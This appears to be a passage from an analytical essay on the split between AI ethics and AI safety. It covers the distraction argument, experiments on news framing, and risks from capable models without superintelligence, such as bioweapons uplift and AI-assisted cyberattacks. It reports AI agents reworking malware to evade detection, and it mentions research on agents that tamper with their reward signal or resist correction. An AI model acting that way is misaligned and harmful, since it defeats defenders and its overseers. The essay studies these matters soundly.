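Field suspects that much of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to say that people overstate the risks. But the correlation was weak, at −0.23, and the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When Field had the participants read a short text about AI, their views barely changed, whichever text they got.

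Only about 10% of the people asked responded, so the percentages may not represent experts in general. People who care about AI safety may have been more likely to reply. None of the nine statements was about an intelligence explosion, so we can't tell how many of the 77% who wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe expected one.

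## Do people confuse the two concerns, and with what effect?

Field's respondents could give separate answers to different questions about AI, but public debate rarely keeps the questions apart. Some critics associate "AI safety" with a machine that redesigns itself within days, and dismiss the whole subject. Some researchers and institutions make this dismissal easier by defining AI safety as the prevention of existential catastrophe. A critic who accepts that definition and finds human extinction far-fetched has little reason to look at the field's other work.

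### "Just science fiction"

In May 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had warned of AI's dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that it was important to recognize "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. The next month, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell called existential risk from AI "just science fiction" in a public debate. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, replies that a person in 1920 would have said the same about a moon landing in 1969. That is true, but people in 1920 also imagined many things that never happened, so a forecast's resemblance to fiction is weak evidence either way.

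These critics accept that AI can do harm. Mittelstadt and Wachter write that experts have warned for years of risks that are "real and here now", but they leave out the risks between those and an intelligence explosion, such as a system much more capable than today's doing great damage without one. Cegłowski's closing plea skips the same risks, moving from the self-improving robot to surveillance with existing software. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, complains that people reduce safety concerns to the intelligence explosion, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that they equate the risks of AI with the risks of AGI.

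A critic can also attack the idea of an intelligence explosion without making this mistake. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examines two publications from that year, the scenario *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares. He writes that both rest on the chain from Good and Bostrom, in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. If he is right, refuting that chain would seriously weaken both. It would do much less damage to the other five of the six arguments that Ngo separated, which don't need an explosion, so a critic would be confusing the two concerns only if they took it as a refutation of AI safety.

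### What do AI safety researchers work on?

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh object to the habit of treating AI safety and existential risk as the same subject, and they review published research to see how well it fits that view. They searched two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as its design or deployment. They added papers they found by following citations from 11 influential works.

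This gave them 2,783 papers. They read the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and dropped any paper that was not mainly about AI, showed no clear concern with making AI safe, or was too specific to one application. They sorted the remaining 383 by the kind of risk each addressed.

The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers. A program that sorts images may fail because someone labeled the training pictures wrongly or because the picture it is given is blurred. Other large groups dealt with systems that nobody can monitor properly and with systems built to the wrong specification. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included work on agents that tamper with their own reward signal or resist correction, as well as the papers that discuss existential risk directly. Most of the research looked to Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh like a continuation of ordinary safety engineering,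 such as that used in aviation.

They name three possible costs of presenting all this as a project to prevent extinction:

- It may exclude researchers who are committed to safety but come to it from another direction.
- The public may conclude that AI safety is only about existential scenarios.
- People who doubt the predictions of extinction may resist safety measures in general.

The third effect matters most here. A legislator who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion might also vote against testing models for dangerous errors, because both concerns go by the same name.

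Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review shows convincingly that a great deal of safety research needs no view about superintelligence, but not how often people use "AI safety" in the narrow sense. A search for "robust" and "machine learning" will find many papers on noisy data, and some of their authors may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. The review also mostly leaves out work that had not been peer reviewed, including the online forums where people who worry about existential risk do much of their writing. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this, and also that they closed their search on November 1, 2023. They did not measure the three harms, which remain plausible guesses.

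### Which definition is better?

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) is more helpful on how people use the term. It distinguishes the definition people give when asked from the one they follow in practice. Many researchers would accept what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. In practice, they argue, the field often follows a Catastrophic Conception, which limits AI safety wholly or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems.

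Their evidence consists of examples. Wikipedia's article on AI safety began with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then said the field is "particularly concerned with existential risks". A 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, several of them prominent in AI, described "The AI Safety Problem" as a threat to the survival or the permanent power of the human species. MIRI explained the need for AI safety work in similar terms.

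Some of the examples are weaker. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also cite a 2020 text by Ngo about "AGI safety" and take him to mean the whole field, but he may have meant only the safety of AGI. The Wikipedia article emphasizes catastrophe without defining the field by it, though this emphasis is still likely to make newcomers think the rest of the field is an afterthought.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept would be best to have. They want one that explains why the standard research topics belong together and that helps to reduce harm. They point out that language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text they learned from. Research on how to look inside a model, or how to train it on human feedback, uses existing models, and its findings may apply to small harms as well as large ones. A definition that admitted only future catastrophes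 would exclude much of the field's central work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject an Engineering Conception, which would admit only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, because it would exclude many proposals for regulation, as well as philosophical arguments about why an AI might seek power.

Their argument about reducing harm is less convincing. They imagine three research communities. One ranks projects purely by how much harm they are expected to prevent, the second considers only catastrophes from future systems, and the third considers only engineering. The first community does best, but that follows from their description of it as the one that always picks the most useful projects. Real researchers can't rank projects so well, and they may favor harms that are easy to measure. It may therefore still be wise to have some researchers focus on one kind of harm, just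 as a hospital that wants to prevent every kind of harm to its patients may be wise to have someone who works only on fire safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a version of this worry, that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it deserved to. They suspect that it doesn't deserve to, but that is a claim about the size of the risks, and one could reject it and still accept their definition.

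An advantage of the broad definition of AI safety is that someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible can work in the field and argue that its money should go to other problems. If the definition were narrow, they would have to argue that the field shouldn't exist. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also conclude that researchers on social and catastrophic harms should publish in the same places, and that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

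### Two camps, or a caricature of two camps?

Those separate teams reflect a division in the wider debate. The term *AI ethics* usually covers the harms of existing systems, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy, misinformation and energy use, while *AI safety* covers machines that people might not be able to control. The two camps quarreled openly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers, who also wanted to limit the damage AI does to society, objected that the letter put speculative risks ahead of harms the industry was already causing.

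Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call this division a "false binary". In the caricature, one camp cares about social justice, sees the problems as social and thinks AI is mostly hype, while the other cares about extinction, sees the problems as technical and believes the hype. Bristow and colleagues point out that many people fit neither description, including security specialists, open-source developers and regulators. Both supposed camps also want stronger regulation and think technology companies neglect their responsibilities. The labels "near-term" for bias and "long-term" for loss of control are misleading too, because bias will be around for the foreseeable future and loss of control might do harm within a decade.

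But Bristow and colleagues think one root of the conflict may be a real disagreement about how likely people are to build AI agents they can't control. One side expects this eventually if the technology keeps developing, and the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two sides also tend to differ in their values. Some want to protect the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, and others give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Changing the vocabulary wouldn't settle either disagreement.

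Häggström, who places himself mainly on the safety side, expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such calls come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He bases this on his reading and conversations. But Bristow and colleagues report that some people in AI safety have dismissed the ethicists' concerns as "pet issues", and that some employers have penalized staff who raised them. People treated this way have some reason to resent the attention given to AI safety.

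One of Häggström's examples shows how people produce the caricature. Hinton once called the replacement of humans by much smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he added that those problems were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström says that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two prominent critics of the safety movement, quoted the comparison but cut what Hinton added. The cut makes Hinton seem to have only one concern, when he had stated two and ranked them.

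Gebru and Torres have their own version of Cegłowski's basket, which they call TESCREAL. The acronym covers seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism (which looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism. They trace the pursuit of AGI to this family of ideas, and Torres suspects that people who now call for caution will join the race once they think they can control the result. This has some support as sociology. Häggström himself notes that the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction while racing ahead. But the history of an idea doesn't show which other ideas it depends on. Bristow and colleagues say that good and bad ideas can be "knotted together", and that somebody has to separate them.

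Häggström isn't always careful about this either. Because the ethicists he has debated offer weak arguments against existential risk, or none, he looks for psychological reasons why they reject it, such as the habit of opening talks with a joke about the *Terminator* films. He admits that this is speculation, but much like Torres, he explains his opponents' belief instead of answering it.

His practical proposal is better. He thinks AI ethics and AI safety are natural allies against the accelerationists, who fear regulation more than they fear AI. He also suggests that safety advocates talk less about generations thousands of years from now and more about people alive today. They could do so without giving up their case, because Shulman and Thornley's calculation justified spending on catastrophic risk without counting future generations.

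### The distraction argument

An alliance makes little sense to people who think that one side is taking the other's place. Many critics argue that talk about extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of this claim from newspapers, blogs and interviews and rebuilt it as a formal argument, which runs roughly like this:

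1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives dominate the debate about policy and ask to regulate themselves.
   - Companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
   - Politicians aim their bills at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today.

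The main source for the first two effects is a 2023 Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors wrote that the specter of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. They wrote that it also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

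Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from current problems. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation and could explain both the investment and the fear of existential risk. Executives are prominent in debates about AI, but they have dominated policy debates in many industries, and they usually play risks down, as tobacco companies did. Among politicians, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills against deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

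The last example is only partly reassuring, because people in the legislature spent months on the vetoed bill that they could have spent on something else. The evidence for the third effect is even thinner. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google withdrew an image generator after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which shows that companies respond to embarrassment but not how they talk to regulators. They conclude that the claims behind the distraction argument are "largely unsupported". That seems fair for the claims about causes, but it doesn't mean that anyone has refuted them. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause.

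The argument about companies' interests has another weakness. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that current problems deserve full attention and was skeptical of speculation about future AI. If talk of extinction served technology companies as well as the editorial suggests, their executives would probably be keener on it. Perhaps different companies benefit from different claims about AI. Even when a company does profit from a warning, the warning may still be true.

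*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, makes a version of the argument that depends only on scarcity and not on any of the four effects. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can't study everything, and money spent on one problem can't be spent on another. They observe that humanity spends little on deflecting asteroids, although an asteroid could wipe us out, because other problems are more pressing. They don't want research on existential risk to stop, but they deny that preventing extinction by a rogue superintelligence should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

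Richards and colleagues distinguish the two concerns more carefully than most critics do. They accept that AI could cause the deaths of millions, for example through a flaw in an automated nuclear weapons system. They say that superintelligence is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for AI to do real harm. They also allow that the fear of superintelligence may have drawn policymakers' attention to safety.

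They also claim that giving priority to existential risk may make it harder to deal with known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Scarcity alone can't support this, because an official who spends a day on biased hiring software has one day less for rogue AI. The claim works only if efforts against today's harms also protect us from the extreme ones. Sometimes they might, as when teaching people to resist AI-written scams could help against a more persuasive machine later. But whether this holds in general depends on what an uncontrollable AI would be like, which is the point in dispute.

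Calling talk of extinction a distraction also assumes that the risk deserves less attention than it gets, so the argument can't be used by itself to show that the risk is small. Häggström makes this point when he calls the reality of the risk a core issue. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called existential risk a ghost story, and if she is right, any money spent on it is too much.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it, and he accuses the editors of Nature of overlooking this. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, about three serious accidents a year. That is roughly one accident in ten million flights, which Price suggests as a very crude upper limit on the risk to the whole species that we could safely ignore. Anyone who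 wants to dismiss the risk from AI therefore needs to be extremely confident, and he doubts that the editors of a journal could be.

Richards and colleagues would call this a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But then his argument rests mostly on those estimates, which depend partly on whether one expects an intelligence explosion. His principle gives a good reason to look into an unlikely disaster, but it doesn't settle how many officials a government should assign to the work.

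In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems, raise a related objection. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future harms could in theory support each other. But they think this stops being true once longtermists count all future lives, because one framework is then "designed to override the other". The objection is strong against anyone who calculates that way but much weaker against a case like Shulman and Thornley's. It has no force against treating the two concerns separately, as Müller and Spielkamp themselves do.

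### What happens to people who read about extinction

Part of the distraction argument is easy to test. If talk of extinction makes people forget about bias and job losses, readers of alarming headlines should care less about those problems. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi checked this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. As Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report, they ran all three between February and June 2024:

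| Experiment | Participants | What they rated |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 3,000 in the United States | Whether AI could cause each problem |
| Study 2 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom | How likely each problem was within ten years, and how large its impact would be |
| Study 3 | 4,800 in the United States | All of these |

Each participant read five headlines with short introductions, except those in a control group, who read none. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate problems such as bias, and another about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in style.

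The headlines about extinction made people modestly more worried about extinction. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised the rating of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3.

Concern about immediate harms didn't fall in any consistent way. In Study 1, readers of the extinction headlines rated AI's ability to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher than the control group did. In Study 3 they rated it 0.12 points higher, but that could be chance, because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If none of them were true, about three or four would still pass the usual 5% test by luck.

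One result did favor the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After correction for multiple tests, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the experiment in the larger Study 3, where the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The drop in Study 2 was probably due to chance, though they could have missed a small effect.

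The experiments also suggest that most ordinary people don't confuse the two concerns. Ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate groups in a factor analysis, a method that finds which answers tend to vary together. Participants in Study 3 thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They thought the impact would be about equally large if either happened. Gilardi concluded in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

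Some people on the other side of the dispute thought this settled the matter. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes checked the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate harms, and it "simply is not true". That goes too far, because participants could rate every problem highly without having to choose between them. Newspapers and ministries do have to choose, since front-page space and budgets are limited. People may go on worrying about biased software while their government spends its time on something else.

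The experiments also measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, which is a poor guide to the effect of several years of news. By 2024 even the control group had seen a year of stories about AI and extinction. If those stories had already shifted people's concerns, comparing the two groups would not show the change.

### Money, expertise and legislators' time

Finding out whether present harms lose money or attention requires looking at institutions. Häggström reports a preliminary study that did this for 2023. Its author tracked several measures of the attention and resources going to AI ethics after that spring's open letters, and found that AI ethics had gained substantially by the end of the year. Swoboda and colleagues rely on the same study when they note that AI ethics organizations kept their funding and that public interest in the subject grew or held steady.

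Häggström argues that alarm about AI can enlarge the pool of money for the social effects of AI, and some of the new money may reach AI ethics. If the pool is fixed, however, whatever goes to safety comes out of ethics. He thinks the evidence so far doesn't settle which effect is stronger. ChatGPT was making everything about AI more prominent at the time, so AI ethics might have gained even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

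The critics may also be complaining that AI ethics has lost relative influence, even if its funding has grown. Suppose that AI ethics and research on existential risk each receive $10 million, and that after a wave of publicity they receive $15 million and $60 million. Ethics has 50% more money than before, but its share of the total has fallen from a half to a fifth. Someone who cares about influence will see a great deal of distraction here, even though someone who looks for growth will see none.

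Müller and Spielkamp provide some figures for the critics' case. Open Philanthropy, a large grant maker with roots in effective altruism, had given $336 million to AI safety. In July 2025 the British government announced the Alignment Project, in which governments, companies and philanthropists pay for research on keeping AI systems to human goals. But Müller and Spielkamp give no matching total for research on present harms, so we can't tell whether either field is crowding out the other. Not all of this money is for preventing extinction, either, since research that makes a model follow its instructions is also useful for ordinary purposes.

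The evidence offered about expertise comes from the United States Senate. In 2022, a fellowship program run by Open Philanthropy placed a specialist in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators who led the Senate's main discussions of AI policy in 2023 and 2024. A well-funded movement can clearly get its people into useful positions, and groups with less money may not have the same chance. But to show distraction, we would need to know what the senators discussed and what they would have discussed otherwise.

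According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords described fears for human existence as exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The committee responsible still thought that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. Like Hinton, it separated the two concerns, but it ranked them in the opposite order.

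Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns centered on existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. They write that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and they tested such messages on 1,063 people. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that readers already take the immediate harms more seriously. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, extinction is unlikely to push other worries about AI out of most people's minds. Grant makers and ministers, a much smaller audience, may not react in the same way.

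## Which dangers of capable models need no superintelligence?

Gary Marcus signed the 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI training, although he doubted that large language models had much to do with AGI. When a colleague asked whether the letter would create unjustified fears of imminent superintelligence, Marcus replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that he was worried about "MAI risk" (mediocre AI risk) instead. He meant the risk from unreliable AI that huge numbers of people use and that companies connect to more and more of the world's software.

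Marcus pointed out that people of ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history, often because of their power rather than their brains. Like Sotala, he used the example of nuclear weapons, since a single idiot with the codes could in principle destroy the world. Language models did little damage while only researchers knew about them. By 2023 criminals had taken an interest, and companies were giving the models access to the outside world. One start-up, Adept, had just raised $350 million to let them operate almost any program. Marcus thought that terrorists with such tools might set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than covid-19, killing many people, though perhaps not everyone. He didn't claim to know how likely this was, and he said the 1% he had mentioned on Twitter was only a thought experiment.

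Marcus's argument needs only the claim that a system with enough access can do great harm without being brilliant, which seems right. But his example of an idiot with weapons codes understates the role of intelligence a little. The codes are dangerous because very clever people built the weapons, and an idiot is unlikely to get hold of them. Intelligence is one of the main ways to gain power, so a cleverer machine, or a person who has one, will tend to gain more access.

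Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* also makes Sotala's point that a few crucial capabilities are enough. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if it can't draft a contract. Because AI has improved unevenly, the article predicts that the first risks to whole societies will come from systems with uneven abilities rather than from AGI.

AI is still uneven, though at a much higher level. In November 2026 Anthropic announced its newest Claude model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. In 30 hours the model had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Yet Anthropic's safety assessment, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the same model, such as citing research that was only superficially relevant to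 the problem.

Marcus's argument and Transformer's have the same general form:

capability + access + (malice or institutional failure) → serious harm

These dangers require capability, access, and either a person who wants to do harm or an organization that fails to catch a mistake. Capability means that an AI can do something dangerous or help a person do it. Access means that someone who would misuse the AI can get it, or that the AI can act on systems people depend on. The AI doesn't need its own goals, and a person can supply any planning or understanding of the situation that it lacks.

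Dynamite fits this formula too, so the formula can't show that AI is especially dangerous. Unlike dynamite, AI can be copied for almost no money, and the same copy can help with both chemistry and hacking. How much danger these differences add depends on the harm. The formula also leaves out AI that escapes human control, which, according to Transformer, would require AGI.

### Biological and chemical weapons

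Few people both want to kill thousands of others and know how to make a weapon that could do it. An AI model might enlarge that group by explaining difficult research and helping to work out why an experiment failed. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers this lowering of barriers the most immediate misuse risk from AI in biology. A model could also help experts design something new. How much a model helps beginners is weak evidence of how much it would help experts, because the two groups get stuck at different points.

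The best experiment on beginners is a randomized trial in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks, without teaching them how to do them. Three of the tasks, the core of the trial, resembled the main steps in making a virus from its genetic code, though the virus was not known to cause disease. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

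Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI made no statistically significant difference to any single task either. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models often gave wrong answers in the task that involved analyzing genetic sequences.

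AI showed some signs of helping. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, against 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would make AI a hindrance, to 2.62.

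The trial may have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few people finished the core tasks that only a very large effect would have shown up. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But they also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, so beginners would probably do worse outside the trial, with or without AI.

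Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models keep improving and people can combine them with specialized tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) similarly says that a general model and a biological design tool may have capabilities together that testing each alone does not reveal.

For newer models, the main public evidence comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it. The higher one, CB-2, covers novel weapons. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the assessment focuses on whether a model can replace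 expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that kept an earlier model below CB-2, and these limited its ability to substitute for scarce human experts.

The trial bears directly on the lower threshold, because most of the participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, much like the people CB-1 describes. They could also use Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had switched on stricter protections in 2025 as a precaution. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies took similar steps in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices. The trial suggests that those models were less dangerous than the companies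 feared. But the companies took these precautions without claiming to have shown that the models were dangerous, and the trial was too small to show that the precautions were unnecessary.

It also doesn't show that models released a year later are safe. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic considered its 2025 models well below the point where they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. For today's models, it wrote, "we cannot make that same assurance". Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold, but it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups.

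In November 2026 the company decided that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 as well. It had asked 32 people to use the model on two projects, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, and 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But they never gave a report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans probably wouldn't work, and saving time on them is not yet much help in making a weapon.

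Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that outsiders don't know what score would have changed it. He also doubts that this way of testing will catch a sudden improvement in advance. That is a serious problem if the failures of judgment keep the model below the threshold, because someone might find a way around them after its release.

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the CB-2 threshold used to be about help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model now meets it only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold, and Mythos 5 may well have met the old one. A company that writes the threshold, runs the tests and sells the model has an interest in the result, however honest it is. The outside review of Mythos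 5.1 sensibly recommends independent risk assessments and new tests developed with third parties.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections against novel weapons to a model it had judged to be below the CB-2 threshold. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, but organizations have to apply for Mythos. Such filters also block legitimate scientists. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Filters of this kind don't protect a model that anyone can download and modify.

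The strongest reason to doubt the danger is that a lack of knowledge may not be what stops most would-be attackers. Bengio and colleagues found that AI can lower some barriers, but Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* reports that they are substantially uncertain how much this affects real-world risk, because such weapons are hard to produce. There is also little evidence of malicious intent. In one case, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, though such research can lead to vaccines. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the scientists Anthropic blocked had disguised the purpose of their work, but that the company wasn't sure what they were trying to do.

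If the danger is real, it can be catastrophic. *CB Threat Models*, by hugobowne, reproduces a definition of CB-1 that refers to weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". For a helpful model to lead to millions of deaths, someone who wants to kill on that scale would also have to overcome the practical obstacles, and the disease would have to spread faster than health authorities could contain it. Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so they are less likely to kill millions.

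The disease would pose an existential risk only if it could kill nearly everyone or make civilization collapse and never recover. Humanity has survived every disease so far, so this would probably take a novel agent, which makes CB-2 the more relevant threshold. A superintelligence might be especially good at designing such an agent, but a group of human experts with a capable model might also manage it.

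### Cyberattacks by criminals and states

A large hacking operation used to need many skilled people to search for weak points, write software and sort through stolen data. AI can do much of that work, so one person can attack more targets, and people without those skills can attempt attacks they couldn't before.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) documents operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, hackers whose methods and targets matched Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They stole emails and software from companies in the drone industry, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. They used AI at every stage. When security products recognized one of their programs, AI agents altered it until the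 products no longer recognized it. Defenders used to gain some time whenever they learned to recognize a new tool, and altering tools this way threatens to take that advantage away.

Criminals used Claude in similar ways to make money. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, broke into a software provider and took the data of roughly 200 of its customers. They also collected login credentials from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The attackers in these cases used Anthropic's ordinary models, and the company found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos.

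Official assessments agree about the trend but have been more cautious about how much AI can do alone. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in real attacks. But they also concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. The systems lost track of the task and needed human help to recover from simple errors.

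That assessment already looks dated. By September, Anthropic was reporting that AI had carried out or coordinated most of the operations the company described, while humans chose the targets and reviewed what was worth taking. Claude models had also entered three organizations' real systems during tests, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes.

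Nobody knows how much of the damage would have happened without AI. ShinyHunters and Russian intelligence were stealing data before they used it. Anthropic tries to estimate what AI added in speed, scale and depth, but it can't rerun the same attack without AI. It also chose its most notable cases and says they "aren't typical misuse", so we can't use them to estimate how common such attacks are. The same skills also help defenders, who can use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. If defenders make better use of AI than attackers do, the total harm could fall even as attacks become more sophisticated.

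These cases are serious crimes, but none comes close to a catastrophe. The most physical threat in Anthropic's account is a claim by hackers that they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Mass deaths would require an attack on something people need to stay alive, such as electricity or water, over a large area and for longer than emergency services could cope. The attacker would also have to want those deaths or cause them by accident. Spies want secrets and extortionists want money, so neither group has much reason to destroy the systems it has broken into, though a government at war might.

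The easiest route from there to existential risk is nuclear war, as in Marcus's example. A cyberattack might convince a government that its enemy was about to strike, and the government might launch its nuclear weapons first. AI would have contributed to the war, but most of the deaths would come from nuclear weapons. The war would be an existential catastrophe only if it left no survivors or if the survivors never rebuilt.

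### Unreliable and manipulative systems in wide use

A system that sometimes fails can do harm without an attacker if enough people rely on it. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. If bad advice seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them each week, a rate chosen only for illustration, that would be at least 7,000 people.

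Copies of a popular model can also all make the same mistake at the same time. Other doctors may correct a colleague who is wrong about a drug, but if a widely used model is wrong about it, millions of people may get the same wrong answer, and asking another copy would do little to catch the error.

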